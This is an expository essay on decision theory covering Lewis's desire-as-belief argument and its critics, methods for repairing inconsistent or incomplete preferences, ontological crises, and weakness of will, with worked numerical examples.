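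This is the same difficulty as before. If Frederic had heard only that the pirates were angry, their anger would have been evidence that it was good, because he would have suspected that Stanley was not an orphan and so deserved it.

Huw Price gave an example that is easier to calculate. A man who cares only about money is the sole heir of his Aunt Agatha. Her death this year would be good by his standards only if there is no recession, because a recession would wipe out her fortune. But Agatha would hate to die while the market is down, so she will try to stay alive if there is a recession. Suppose the chance of a recession is 50%, and that Agatha has a 20% chance of dying if there is one and a 60% chance if there isn't.

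The heir's credence that her death would be good is 0.5, the chance of no recession. But the chance that she dies without a recession is 0.3, and the chance that she dies in one is 0.1. If she dies, the chance of no recession is therefore 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75, so Jeffrey's rule gives her death a utility of 0.75.

Price responded by changing the thesis to U(A) = Cr(A° given A), which gives the right answer here. Piller objects that someone who believes only good things happen would then give both rain and no rain tomorrow a utility of 1. But that seems the right attitude for such a person, who has no reason to hope for one more than the other.

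Lewis complained instead that Price's formula amounts to saying that every rational person wants things only as far as they make a single proposition likely, "something objectively good happens". Rational people with the same evidence would then all want the same things. Lewis didn't try to refute this view, but said it was not the kind of opposition to Hume that he had meant to test.

### Desire as expected goodness

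Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replied that neither Hume's followers nor their opponents need the desire-as-belief thesis. Both can say that a rational person desires a thing to the degree of its expected goodness. To calculate this, we group complete outcomes by how good they are and take the average:

U(A) = the sum of g × Cr(the outcome is good to degree g, given A), for every degree g

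For the heir this gives 1 × 0.75 + 0 × 0.25 = 0.75. For the host it gives 0.6 both before and after her friend's remark. Bradley and Stefánsson show that if an outcome's utility is its degree of goodness, Broome's formula follows from Jeffrey's rule, so the two can't conflict.

Broome's version also avoids an objection to the original thesis that is unrelated to invariance. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine that their friends Ann and Bob have fallen overboard and will drown without help. They are almost certain that saving Ann would be good, and they find saving both about twice as desirable as saving her alone. The desire-as-belief thesis would then require them to be about twice as confident that saving both would be good, which is impossible. If six friends had fallen in, the thesis would require their confidence that saving a particular one would be good to be at most one in six.

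The thesis fails here because it treats goodness as all or nothing, so a strong desire can only express great confidence that something is good. Broome's formula represents how good something is separately from how likely it is. Lewis considered a version of his thesis with degrees of goodness, in which U(A) is the sum of g × Cr(A is good to degree g). That version can handle Ann and Bob, but his proof applies to it too.

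Broome gives up the direct link between wanting a thing and believing that it is good, and instead makes desires depend on beliefs about how good complete outcomes are. Williams thinks it natural to want more, such as an explanation of how believing that it is good to give this money to charity can motivate someone to give it. The heir also still has a credence of 0.5 that Agatha's death would be good, and nothing in his desires matches that credence.

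The formula doesn't settle the dispute with Hume either. As Broome says, a follower of Hume will hold that people's desires ultimately determine how good an outcome is, and an opponent will deny it. But Broome's reply is the most useful one for someone who wants to know whether her desires fit her values, because it gives her a standard she can still meet as she learns more.

### Measuring desire by what an event would cause

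In *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) offer Hume's opponents three replies to Lewis's result. The opponents can say that the result applies only to impossibly idealised agents, or that decision theory cannot express their view. They can also measure the desire for A by causal decision theory, which weights outcomes by how likely they would be if A came about and ignores anything A merely indicates.

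Agatha's death would be a sign of a healthy economy, but it wouldn't cause one. If she were to die, the chance of no recession would still be 50%, so the causal utility of her death is 0.5, which equals the heir's credence that her death would be good. If he learns that she has died, both figures rise to 0.75. Causal utility therefore doesn't obey invariance, and Lewis's derivation fails at step 4.

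Lewis favoured causal decision theory for deciding what to do, but he thought evidential decision theory was right for measuring how desirable something is. Byrne and Hájek dislike this separation of desirability from rational choice. It would be odd if it could be rational for a person to prevent something that they want, all things considered, and have the power to bring about.

Williams answers that the causal version usually fails too. He considers an agent who already knows how everything that matters depends on A. For this agent, what A would cause is the same as what A is a sign of, so the causal weights equal the evidential ones and step 5 holds again. Suppose the host knows what would happen if John came, and doubts only whether it would be good. Then, as before, her friend's remark raises her credence to 0.75 but leaves the causal utility of his coming at 0.6.

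Williams finds one form of causal decision theory that avoids the problem. In this theory, "A is good" means "if A were true, something good would happen", and the agent weights outcomes by their credence in conditionals of this kind. Supposing A twice is the same as supposing it once, so the equation that causes the problem always holds.

But Williams thinks that following this theory would lead to terrible choices. Suppose the devil offers you a game in which you toss a fair coin a great many times. If it lands heads every time, you go to hell, and otherwise you get two sweets. If you refuse, you get one sweet. According to some theories of conditionals, including Lewis's, it is true that if you tossed the coin that often, it wouldn't land heads every time. Under the theory Williams is criticizing, hell then gets no weight, and you should play for the extra sweet. He grants that his example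 depends on those theories of conditionals, but he expects similar problems whenever the weights differ from the known chances.

The story of Ann and Bob also counts against the simple causal version. Saving both would have about twice the value of saving one, however we calculate the weights.

### Goodness that depends on the agent's state of mind

In Lewis's thesis, A° is the same proposition for everyone at all times. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) let it vary with the agent's credences and utilities. On their view, when the host hears her friend's remark, the content of "it would be good if John came" may change along with her credences, so that her credence in it stays at 0.6. Lewis's proof doesn't apply, because it assumes the content stays fixed while the credences change.

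Lewis had foreseen this reply and called it "too easy". For almost any degree of desire, the agent believes some proposition to the same degree, but this doesn't make it a proposition about goodness. Hájek and Pettit answer that some well-known ethical theories make evaluations depend on the agent. On one theory, "that is good" means "I approve of that". On others, the right act is the one with the best expected results given the agent's beliefs, so the right act changes as the agent learns.

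The usual objection is that people could no longer disagree about what is good. If Mary says that a plan is good and John says it isn't, each reports their own attitude, and both reports may be true. Hájek and Pettit reply that people who assume their minds work alike will take a difference in attitude as a sign that one of them has made a mistake. The reply is most convincing for "right", because two people who expect different results from the same act may have different information.

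Piller's own solution also lets the content change. He thinks that degrees of goodness are themselves expectations, so the heir should be certain that Agatha's death is good to degree 0.75. If the heir hears of a recession, he should become certain that her death is good to degree 0. Piller compares this to being certain that one is 50% confident of rain and then, after seeing the clouds, being certain that one is 90% confident. In both cases the new belief is about a different degree, so the change only seems to break the usual rule for learning, under which a credence of 1 can never fall.

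On Piller's account, matching belief to desire takes little more than awareness of one's own expectations, and a follower of Hume can accept that. The account is coherent for one use of "good", but it helps less with stated values. When the man on the sofa says it is good to help sick friends, he means something that doesn't depend on his mood. If "good" just meant whatever he was inclined to do, his conflict would disappear, but only because his claim would no longer be about what his friend needs.

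### Giving up invariance

Other critics blame step 4. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, begin with a case in which the thesis and invariance can both be true. They divide each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and multiply the agent's credences in the two to get her credence in the whole. Learning a fact then never changes her beliefs about what is good, so if her desires match those beliefs, they still match however many facts she learns. The friend's remark causes a problem only because it mixes a fact with an evaluation.

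Such an agent can never treat a fact as evidence about what is good, as people do with John's mood or the state of the economy. Bradley and List think the thesis is most defensible when it covers only complete descriptions of the facts, which leave nothing to find out. Where facts and values are correlated, they say, Hume's opponents should give up invariance instead. If John's coming is evidence that it is good that he came, we should expect learning that he came to change how the host values it.

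Bradley and Stefánsson add that invariance conflicts with the standard form of Jeffrey's own theory, in which a proposition that is bound to be true, such as "I will survive the day or I won't", always has a utility of 0. If survival has a credence of 50%, it might have a utility of 10 and death −10, which average to 0. If the credence rises to 99% and the difference between the two utilities stays at 20, they become 0.2 and −19.8. Once survival is certain, its utility is 0. This makes sense if utility measures how welcome a piece of news would be, or how much a person would pay to make something true, since nobody pays for what they already have.

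Lewis argued that a complete outcome includes a hypothesis about what is good, so the outcome's value doesn't depend on the agent's opinions. He wrote that if pain were the only good and everyone were about to suffer forever, that would be good, although he gave the case almost no credence. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that such an outcome would also have to include a claim about its own goodness, and that Hume's opponents needn't believe that such self-evaluating propositions exist.

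These objections weaken the proof, but they don't rescue the original thesis. To compare utilities with credences, we need a fixed scale, for instance one where 0 is certainly bad and 1 is certainly good. On that scale, good news can raise the utility of "I will survive the day or I won't", and U(A) need not fall as A becomes certain. Bradley and Stefánsson mention this way of reading Jeffrey's theory but set it aside. The host's figures of 0.6 and 0.75 are on such a scale, and they differ whatever we say about the survival example.

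Bradley and Stefánsson also reject the original thesis because of the case of Ann and Bob. They prefer Broome's, modified to fit their zero point. As an agent learns things, the utilities of outcomes change, so the set of outcomes that are "good to degree g" changes too. They stress that the ranking of outcomes from worst to best can stay the same while the utilities change, and can be as objective as anyone likes.

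### Are "A" and "A is good" independent?

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, accepts invariance for the sake of argument. He challenges the assumption behind the host's table, that "John comes" and "it would be good if John came" can be true or false in any combination, with any credences.

Let H be the proposition that something good happens. It would certainly be good if something good happened, so by the thesis H has a utility of 1 and its negation a utility of 0. Campbell derives from this, using Jeffrey's rule, that U(A) = Cr(H given A). But the thesis also says that U(A) = Cr(A°), so

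Cr(A°) = Cr(H given A)

The host's credence that it would be good for John to come is therefore conditional on his coming, so learning that he does come can't change it. Her friend's remark can't change it either, because it rules out none of the ways in which he might come. If the thesis is true, her credence should have stayed at 0.6, and Lewis assumed otherwise without argument.

Campbell's equation conflicts with another of Lewis's results, from 1976, that the credence in a fixed proposition cannot always equal a conditional credence. If the host learned that H is true, her Cr(H given A) would become 1, so her Cr(A°) would too. If she learned that H is false, both would become 0. Her present Cr(A°) is the average of 1 and 0, weighted by her credences in H and its negation, so it equals Cr(H). This is true of any A that leaves H open, so she would have to think that John's coming and the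 roof's falling in were equally likely to be good.

Campbell replies that this is a different argument from the one he set out to refute, and that philosophers dispute it. But anyone who wants to keep the thesis has to answer this argument too. Bradley and Stefánsson answer it by letting the content of A° change as the agent learns. This brings back Hájek and Pettit's proposal, along with its drawbacks.

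### When desires and beliefs about value differ

None of these replies saves the thesis in its original form without unacceptable consequences, so a gap between how much someone wants a thing and how confident she is that it would be good doesn't show that she is irrational. The host has such a gap because she responded correctly to her friend's remark. As Williams notes, the proof allows desire and confidence to match at a particular moment, but they may stop matching when new information arrives.

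So people can't work out what their utilities should be by asking how sure they are that various things are good. Someone who is equally sure that saving one friend would be good and that saving two would be good still needs to know how much better saving two would be. She also has to consider what else is likely to be true if either happens, as the heir does with the economy.

The theorem doesn't excuse the man on the sofa. He knows well enough what would happen if he shopped for his friend or stayed at home, so the expected goodness of each option is just how good he thinks it is. His desires rank the two options in the opposite order, so he fails Broome's test, which Lewis's proof doesn't apply to.

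The theorem doesn't show that Hume was right about motivation either. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the thesis is about what rationality requires, and that everyday experience would refute it if it were a claim about ordinary people. Hume's followers could accept that rationality requires people with certain beliefs to have certain desires, because people can fail to be rational. Their opponents can give up Lewis's equation and still hold that beliefs about what is good produce desires in some less exact way.

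Psychologists would have to study people like the man on the sofa to find out how often such beliefs produce desires, how strong those desires are, and whether his belief that he should help will ever make him get up. The proof compares a person's credences and utilities before and after she learns something, but it doesn't describe how a belief motivates anyone.

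## Repairing inconsistent preferences

Someone whose preferences run in a circle may want to fix them, even if nobody ever exploits them to take her money. Consistency alone doesn't determine which ranking she should adopt, because any ranking is consistent, even one that puts her favourite food last. Repair methods therefore look for consistent preferences as close as possible to her current ones, though they differ in how they measure closeness.

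### Changing as few preferences as possible

niplav (2023), who writes online under that name, looked for procedures that would make preferences fit von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The full study, *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, draws a dot for each option and an arrow for each preference. A repair adds and removes arrows until they form a single ranking without ties. Filling a gap takes one change, and reversing a preference takes two, because the old arrow has to go before the opposite one can replace it. The method picks whichever rankings need the fewest changes.

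A diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion can break the circle by reversing any one of these preferences.

| Preference she reverses | New ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Mushroom over onion | Onion, pineapple, mushroom |
| Onion over pineapple | Pineapple, mushroom, onion |
| Pineapple over mushroom | Mushroom, onion, pineapple |

Each repair takes two changes. The other three possible rankings would each reverse two preferences, so the method rules out half of the rankings. But each repair puts a different pizza first, so any of the three could still win.

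In other cases the method does single out one preference, though perhaps not the right one. Suppose someone prefers apples to bread, bread to cheese and cheese to apples. She also prefers bread to dates and dates to apples. Her preference for apples over bread is part of both circles, so reversing it breaks both. The method will reverse it even if it is the preference she is surest of, because it counts preferences without weighting them by importance.

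The method leaves a consistent ranking unchanged. If she prefers every fruit to every vegetable, the repaired ranking will put every fruit above every vegetable, however confused she is about the order within each group. But the method seldom gives a single answer. Over all possible patterns of arrows, the average number of equally good repairs is 2.6 for three options, 4.9 for four and 9.4 for five. Many of those patterns are messier than anyone's real preferences, so these averages may overstate the problem. The repairs are also hard to calculate. With 20 options there are about 2.4 quintillion rankings, and the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

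One might also want a repair to keep the parts of her preferences that are already consistent. If she is consistent about fruit and about dairy, but not about food in general, at least one suggested ranking should keep her order for fruit, and at least one should keep her order for dairy. The fewest-changes method fails this test, since it never keeps apples over bread in the example above. The study also proves that no method can both pass the test and always return a manageable number of rankings.

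The proof stacks circles of preferences on top of each other. Suppose there are ten groups of three dishes. She prefers every dish in a higher group to every dish in a lower one, but her preferences within each group form a circle. A consistent part of her preferences can include only two dishes from each group, and there are three ways to choose them, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 consistent parts that can't be made any larger. A ranking can keep at most two of the three preferences in each circle, so it contains at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these parts. Keeping all 59,049 parts therefore takes at least 58 rankings. With 100 groups, keeping all the parts takes more than 400 quadrillion rankings. Listing that many takes too long, so the test also conflicts with the requirement that a method always finish in a reasonable time.

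She could still describe all those rankings in one sentence by saying that the groups stay in order and each circle can be broken anywhere. The study mentions this kind of shortcut and suggests that it may not always work, but gives no example where it fails.

### Fitting utilities to strengths of preference

The diner might be able to say how strongly she prefers one pizza to another, for instance by stating how much she would pay to swap them. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, use such strengths to find a ranking. They choose utilities whose differences match the strengths with the smallest sum of squared errors.

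Suppose A beats B by 4, B beats C by 4, and C beats A by 1. If a, b and c are the utilities, then a − b should be 4, b − c should be 4 and c − a should be 1. This is impossible, because the three differences always add up to 0 and her strengths add up to 9. The best fit makes

(a − b − 4)² + (b − c − 4)² + (c − a − 1)²

as small as possible. If she has compared every pair, there is a shortcut: add up the margins by which an option wins, subtract those by which it loses, and divide by the number of options. This gives A a utility of (4 − 1)/3 = 1, B (4 − 4)/3 = 0 and C (1 − 4)/3 = −1.

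| Comparison | Her strength | Fitted difference | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B over C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| C over A | 1 | −2 | 3 |

The fitted utilities put A above C, which reverses her preference for C over A. That was her weakest preference, so it is a sensible one to give up. The fitted utilities also leave only one winner, whereas counting how many preferences change would have left three possible winners.

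But the utilities fit her preferences poorly. They leave a remainder, which is a circle in which each option beats the next by 3. The squares of her preference strengths add up to 33, and the circle accounts for 27 of that, or 82%. Jiang and colleagues recommend reporting the size of this remainder alongside the ranking, as a "certificate of reliability". With a remainder this large, she shouldn't put much trust in A's victory. If the three strengths had been equal, the circle would have accounted for everything, all three utilities would have been 0, and the method would have rated the pizzas as equally good.

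The remainder can also show where the preferences are inconsistent. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Their ranking of the two groups is reliable, even though their ranking of the foods within each group is not.

Jiang and colleagues also stress that a circle needn't be a mistake, because someone who judges by several criteria can have one. Consistent rankings can also combine into a circle, as the adviser's did when she chose where to meet her student. In *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), three judges' rankings combine into a circle of equally strong preferences. A least-squares fit would give the options equal scores, although none of the judges thinks they are equal. Some statisticians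 therefore keep the circular part. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), for example, separates people's preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part.

Least squares can reorder preferences even when they contain no circle. Suppose a person prefers A to B by 5, B to C by 1, and A to C by 1. Her ranking of A, B, C is consistent, but the strengths don't add up, since A should beat C by 6. The fitted utilities are 2 for A, −1.33 for B and −0.67 for C, so C moves ahead of B. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) points out that comparisons can have a circular part and still be transitive, and that they become intransitive when that part dominates. This method therefore suits a person only if she trusts the strengths she reports as well as her ranking. Setting every strength to 1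 leaves a complete, consistent ranking unchanged, but it ignores how strongly she prefers one option to another.

Neither method repairs the Allais choices. These choices don't form a circle, so there is nothing to reverse by counting changes. Strengths of preference between prizes don't help either, because the conflict appears only when the prizes are mixed with different chances. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* offers no repair for this kind of inconsistency.

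### Weighing beliefs and utilities together

A person's beliefs can also conflict with each other or with what she wants. Suppose one friend tells a woman that a restaurant has a 90% chance of being open, and another says 50%. *Local Inconsistency Resolution* (Samiei, Shakerinava and colleagues, 2026) measures such conflicts by finding the probabilities that best fit all the claims at once. It scores the misfit with each claim by relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and multiplies that score by her confidence in the claim. If she trusts her friends equally, the best compromise is 75%. The misfit that remains is the inconsistency, and she reduces it by revising some of the claims.

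She doesn't have to consider every claim at once. In each round, the method selects which claims to consider and which ones it may change. It then adjusts the changeable claims to reduce the inconsistency among those being considered.

Samiei and colleagues include utilities by imagining an optimistic part of the mind, called Faith, that disbelieves worse outcomes more strongly. Suppose the woman can choose between a certain 5 units of utility and a gamble with a 10% chance of 10 units and a 90% chance of nothing. If she has unlimited confidence in her beliefs, the least inconsistent action is the one with the highest expected utility, so she takes the 5. If Faith has unlimited weight, she gambles, because the gamble could lead to the best outcome. Between these extremes, let r be Faith's weight divided by the weight of her beliefs. She compares e⁵ʳ for the certain 5 with 0.9 + 0.1e¹⁰ʳ for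 the gamble, and she gambles when r is above about 0.44.

An agent can reduce this kind of conflict by changing what she does, what she wants or what she believes. Changing what she wants, so that she is content with what she has, may be wise or may be sour grapes. Samiei and colleagues advise against changing her beliefs to suit her wishes, because wishful thinking may lead to more inconsistency later. Someone has to decide beforehand which of the three the method may adjust, so it leaves most of her question about what to change unanswered.

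The decision model also assumes from the start that her utilities form a single function, so it can't resolve the circular pizza preferences. It helps someone who knows what she wants but whose wants, beliefs and actions don't fit together.

Working on one part at a time has its own risk, because fixing one inconsistency can create others. Samiei and colleagues leave open when the process converges. Katja Grace, in an example quoted in *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, describes someone who prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The person notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. But the person still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, and now values bananas and pears equally, so the new preferences are as inconsistent as the old ones.

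Sometimes it is better not to repair an inconsistency straight away. *Probabilistic Dependency Graphs* (2020), which introduced the kind of model that Samiei and colleagues use, describes a visitor to another district whose information about guns is inconsistent, perhaps because she has mixed up two definitions of "gun". If she averaged the figures immediately, she would lose the original information and the chance to notice the conflict and look up the law. The same goes for preferences. Emily's refusal to swap mugs only looked inconsistent, so she had nothing to repair.

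### Would subagents fill the gaps?

A person whose preferences contain a gap rather than a circle could leave the gap alone. Much of the debate about whether this is wise uses groups as a model, because a group whose members all have a veto has the same kind of gaps. John Wentworth once argued that an agent with gaps can be seen as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function, and that such a committee needn't be exploitable. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that competition stops systems from being drained of resources but doesn't stop their preferences from depending on what they already have. The other replies that such systems pass up gains.

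Wentworth came to accept that reply, and *Why Not Subagents?* defends it with the example of John and David, who share a pizza and give three of the toppings these utilities:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Two people sharing a pizza will swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. No utility function fits these preferences. If being unable to rank two pizzas meant they had equal utility, anchovy would have to equal both mushroom and pepperoni, but pepperoni must have higher utility than mushroom.

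Suppose that next year they expect 20 evenings when they have mushroom and could swap it for anchovy, and 60 when they have anchovy and could swap it for pepperoni. At present John vetoes the first kind of swap and David vetoes the second. If both gave up their vetoes, John would gain 100 units of utility and David would lose 20, so David wouldn't agree. But John could give up his veto for certain while they draw lots to give David a one-third chance of losing his. They would then expect 20 swaps of each kind. On average, the number of anchovy pizzas would stay the same, 20 mushroom pizzas would become pepperoni, and John and David would each gain 20 units.

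The essay concludes that agents with gaps like this have a reason to fill them, and that a utility function fits their preferences once no such gaps are left. It also notes some weak points. For example, if John and David disagree about which swaps are coming, there may be no odds that suit both, although they might be able to bet with each other instead.

A critic replied that John and David miss out on gains because they refuse swaps without looking ahead. If they have mushroom and know they can trade anchovy for pepperoni later, they can accept the anchovy and end up with pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. They don't need to fill any gap in their preferences. If they can't look ahead, they won't know they have missed the pepperoni, so missing it gives them no reason to change.

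Wentworth answered that even far-sighted agents often don't know what offers are coming. The critic replied by treating the swap as a gamble. Suppose the chance of a later pepperoni offer is q, and John and David will accept it if it comes. For John, taking the anchovy is then worth 3q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, while keeping the mushroom is worth 2. David gains from the swap either way, so both want it if q is above one half. If q is lower, John would rather keep the mushroom, and neither choice is clearly worse for the pair.

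This reply works when both swaps can happen on the same evening. In the year of pizzas they fall on different evenings, so John and David need a plan, close to the contract in the essay, that each will stick to even when he would rather use his veto. Wentworth suggested that an agent who follows the critic's advice gradually fills in the gaps in its preferences. The critic answered that this might take a very long time or never finish, but conceded that such an agent may have no reason to keep the gaps.

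The essay shows that fixed vetoes can waste opportunities and that filling gaps in preferences is one way to prevent this, but it doesn't show that every gap must be filled. A plan only needs to cover the swaps that John and David expect. Sartre's young man, who must choose once between his mother and the Resistance, has no series of swaps to gain from. Some AI researchers care whether such gaps must be filled because Elliott Thornley has proposed using them to design AI systems that people can reliably shut down.

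### When someone has to rank what she can't compare

Forcing a person to fill a gap in her preferences on the spot can make her look irrational. Suppose a woman judges jobs by how interesting and how secure they are, on separate scales. Job X scores 8 for interest and 2 for security, and job Y scores 4 and 6. She can't say which is better. If someone insists on an answer, she may give interest a weight of w and security a weight of 1 − w. X is then worth 2 + 6w and Y is worth 6 − 2w, so she picks X if w is above one half. If w varies a little around one half from day to day, she will sometimes pick X and sometimes Y.

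Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that an observer who assumes a single utility function will see a rational person who chooses like this as someone who makes random errors. The observer could notice that the rational person's apparent errors are larger when each job is better on one of the two scores. She will never choose a job that scores 7 and 1 over X, which scores higher on both.

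The paper is about AI assistants that learn what people want from their choices. In its model, an assistant that is certain of a person's utilities but treats her as prone to error never hands a decision back to her. The problem goes away if she is rational and can answer "I can't compare these". Benavoli and colleagues complain that people who collect such choices to train AI models generally don't allow that answer.

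If the woman uses different weights in different questions about three jobs, her answers can form a circle. A repair method would then remove an inconsistency that the questions had created. So before repairing a circle, it is worth asking whether she could say that she had no preference.

### When the things a person valued no longer appear in her picture of the world

People can also lose consistent preferences by learning something. Someone may want her life to continue, and then read Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, with its stories of teleported, divided and merged people. Afterwards she may doubt that anyone "continues" in the sense she had in mind. She will probably still care about continuing, but she will have to work out what she now wants. In 2011 de Blanc called this kind of situation an ontological crisis.

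One way to carry preferences over to new categories is to divide each old category among the new ones. Suppose a girl prefers land animals to air animals by 1 unit, and air animals to water animals by 1 unit. She then learns to sort animals into mammals, insects, birds and fish. She decides that land animals are 50% mammals and 50% insects, that air animals are 50% birds, 40% insects and 10% mammals (bats), and that water animals are 90% fish and 10% mammals (whales).

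*Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* proposes a method in which each old preference adds to the new ones in proportion to these shares. Her preference for land over air adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 to mammals over insects. But her old preferences also add 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.04 = 0.19 to insects over mammals, mostly because whales live in the water. After these cancel, mammals lead insects by 0.01. A least-squares fit to all the new strengths then gives insects 0.375, mammals 0.3, birds 0 and fish −0.675, so insects rank first despite mammals' small lead over them.

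This happens because insects make up more of the old categories than mammals do, so they beat birds and fish by larger totals. Those larger totals have nothing to do with how much she likes insects. Since her old preferences already fitted a utility function, she could average the utilities instead. If land animals are worth 2, air animals 1 and water animals 0, and the three groups are equally large, mammals are worth 1.57 on average and insects 1.56.

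The shares needn't add up to 100%. If an old category was partly confused, some of it is left unassigned, and if the thing never existed, all of it is. The result can then depend on the order of the repairs. Suppose someone prefers tea to nectar and nectar to cocoa, each by 1, and has never compared tea with cocoa. She then learns that nectar is a myth. If she has already fitted utilities, tea has 1 and cocoa has −1, so she still prefers tea. If she drops nectar before fitting, she has no comparisons left, and the fit gives tea and cocoa equal utility.

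De Blanc's own method doesn't need anyone to supply the shares. It looks for the translation between the agent's old and new pictures of the world that makes them behave most alike when the agent does the same things, then uses that translation to carry over the agent's utilities. De Blanc notes that the calculation isn't practical for large models of the world. The method also assumes that things that behave alike are equally valuable, which someone would question after reading about a perfect duplicate of herself.

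The reader of Parfit has to decide how much of what she called "continuing" was about her body, how much was about her memories, and how much was about nothing at all. Setting these shares is the hard part, and she has to do it before she can do the arithmetic.

### Is "closest" just "most convenient"?

In an online discussion about which values to build into a powerful AI, one participant objected to looking for consistent values close to our own. The participant said that it would be too easy to call values close because they were convenient to work with, and that acting on the substitutes would make them less and less like the originals.

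The first worry is justified, because different measures of closeness give different results. When A beat B by 5 and each beat C by 1, counting changes left the ranking unchanged, but least squares moved C ahead of B. Someone who sees the results before choosing a measure can often get the result they want. Axioms can also be chosen for convenience, as when niplav adopted von Neumann and Morgenstern's "purely out of convenience", hoping that the lessons would carry over to whatever theory of rational preference turns out to be right. This is a reasonable way to start a study, but it gives no one a reason to change their preferences.

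The second worry depends on how many options the person has. Suppose spending x evenings a month with friends is worth x − x²/20 to her, which is highest at 10 evenings. A simpler function, 0.9x, is very close to this for small numbers. One evening is worth 0.95 by the original and 0.9 by the substitute, and two are worth 1.8 by both. While she can manage at most two evenings, both functions are highest at two. If she gets more free time and can manage 20, the substitute is highest at 20, which is worth nothing by the original. She is then using the substitute outside the range where anyone checked it.

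A defender of consistent values answered that consistency restricts an agent very little, since it only requires her to order possible worlds. If she would be happy with some world, she can rank it first, so with enough power she can reach any acceptable outcome that an inconsistent agent could. This is true, but it assumes that she already knows which world to rank first. A repair method starts from the comparisons she has made and fills in the ones she hasn't, and the filled-in comparisons are the most likely to be wrong.

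She can partly protect herself by choosing the measure of closeness before she sees the results and by checking each preference the repair would reverse. If she would rather keep one of them, she can have the method change something else. She can also keep only the preferences that all the best repairs share and leave the other pairs unranked. The shared preferences never form a circle, because each repair is a ranking and no ranking contains one. With the ten groups of dishes, she would keep her order between the groups and leave the dishes within each group unranked. With the three pizzas, the best repairs share no preferences, so she would leave all three unranked.

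## Choosing when motivations do not follow values

A person can have consistent preferences, know what she values, and still expect to do something else when the time comes. Repairing her ranking won't help, because she doesn't expect to follow it. She has to decide how far to plan around her own future behaviour and how far to try to change it.

### Davidson's puzzle

The man who thought he should shop for his sick friend but stayed on the sofa is an example of what philosophers call weakness of will, or akrasia. He acted freely and intentionally against his own judgement of what would be best overall. Socrates held that nobody ever does this. In 1970 Donald Davidson identified two principles that make Socrates' view tempting, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out together with the debate that followed:

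- P1: If someone wants to do A more than she wants to do B, and thinks she is free to do either, then she will do A if she does either of them intentionally.
- P2: If someone judges that it would be better to do A than B, then she wants to do A more than she wants to do B.

If P1 and P2 are both true, nobody who thinks A is better than B ever intentionally does B instead. But Davidson was certain that people do. The man on the sofa fits P1, because staying at home moved him more strongly than shopping did. The problem is P2, which links what moves him to what he judges best.

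R. M. Hare accepted Socrates' conclusion. He thought that to judge "I ought to go" is to accept the command "Let me go", and that anyone who sincerely accepts a command to himself carries it out if he can. So for Hare, either the man was unable to get up, or by "ought" he meant only that other people would say he ought to go. Both happen, but they don't cover every case. J. L. Austin described taking two segments of an ice-cream dessert that had only one for each diner. He did so without snatching or losing control of himself, and he wrote that "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse."

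Davidson kept both principles and distinguished the judgement "given everything I have considered, A looks better" from the judgement "A is better". Similarly, Hercule Poirot can think that all his evidence points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard did it. P2 applies only to the second judgement, and Davidson's weak-willed people make the first but not the second. They don't contradict themselves, but they break Davidson's principle of continence, which is to do what one judges best on all the available reasons. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a woman eats a cake because it is delicious, although she thinks its effect on her health matters more.

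Michael Bratman replied to Davidson with the story of Sam, who is deep into a bottle of wine although he needs a clear head early the next morning. A friend assumes that Sam thinks it best to drink. Sam says that he isn't that stupid, that it would be best to stop, and that he is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam hasn't really concluded that stopping would be better, which is hard to believe.

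The simplest way to allow for Sam's case is to deny that P2 is always true. Alfred Mele holds that a want can move someone more or less strongly than the person thinks its object deserves, for instance because a reward is close. This denial can go too far, though. Hare pointed out that if judgements about what is best had no special link to action, ignoring them would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest and picking up another. But even if P2 is not always true, it can still describe how people want things when they are thinking and acting well. That would explain why Sam's behaviour is puzzling but possible.

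Richard Holton thought that "weakness of will" usually means giving up a resolution too easily, rather than akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgement. A resolution is an intention formed to withstand feelings one expects to have later. Suppose someone resolves on Monday to run on Tuesday, but on Tuesday she feels lazy and decides that running isn't worth it after all. If she skips the run, she isn't acting against her current judgement, but her will is weak in Holton's sense. Holton first called akrasia a philosophers' invention, then withdrew the claim in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, written with Joshua May, admitting that he had done no real empirical work on how people use the words. Both failures are real whatever we call them, and giving up a resolution in this way shows that a person's judgement can change along with her motives as a temptation gets closer.

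### A preference that reverses as time passes

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains such changes by the way people value things they have to wait for. According to Ainslie (2017), the value of a delayed reward falls along a hyperbola, with a steep drop for the first short delay and a much gentler one after that. In the simplest version,

value = amount ÷ (1 + delay in days)

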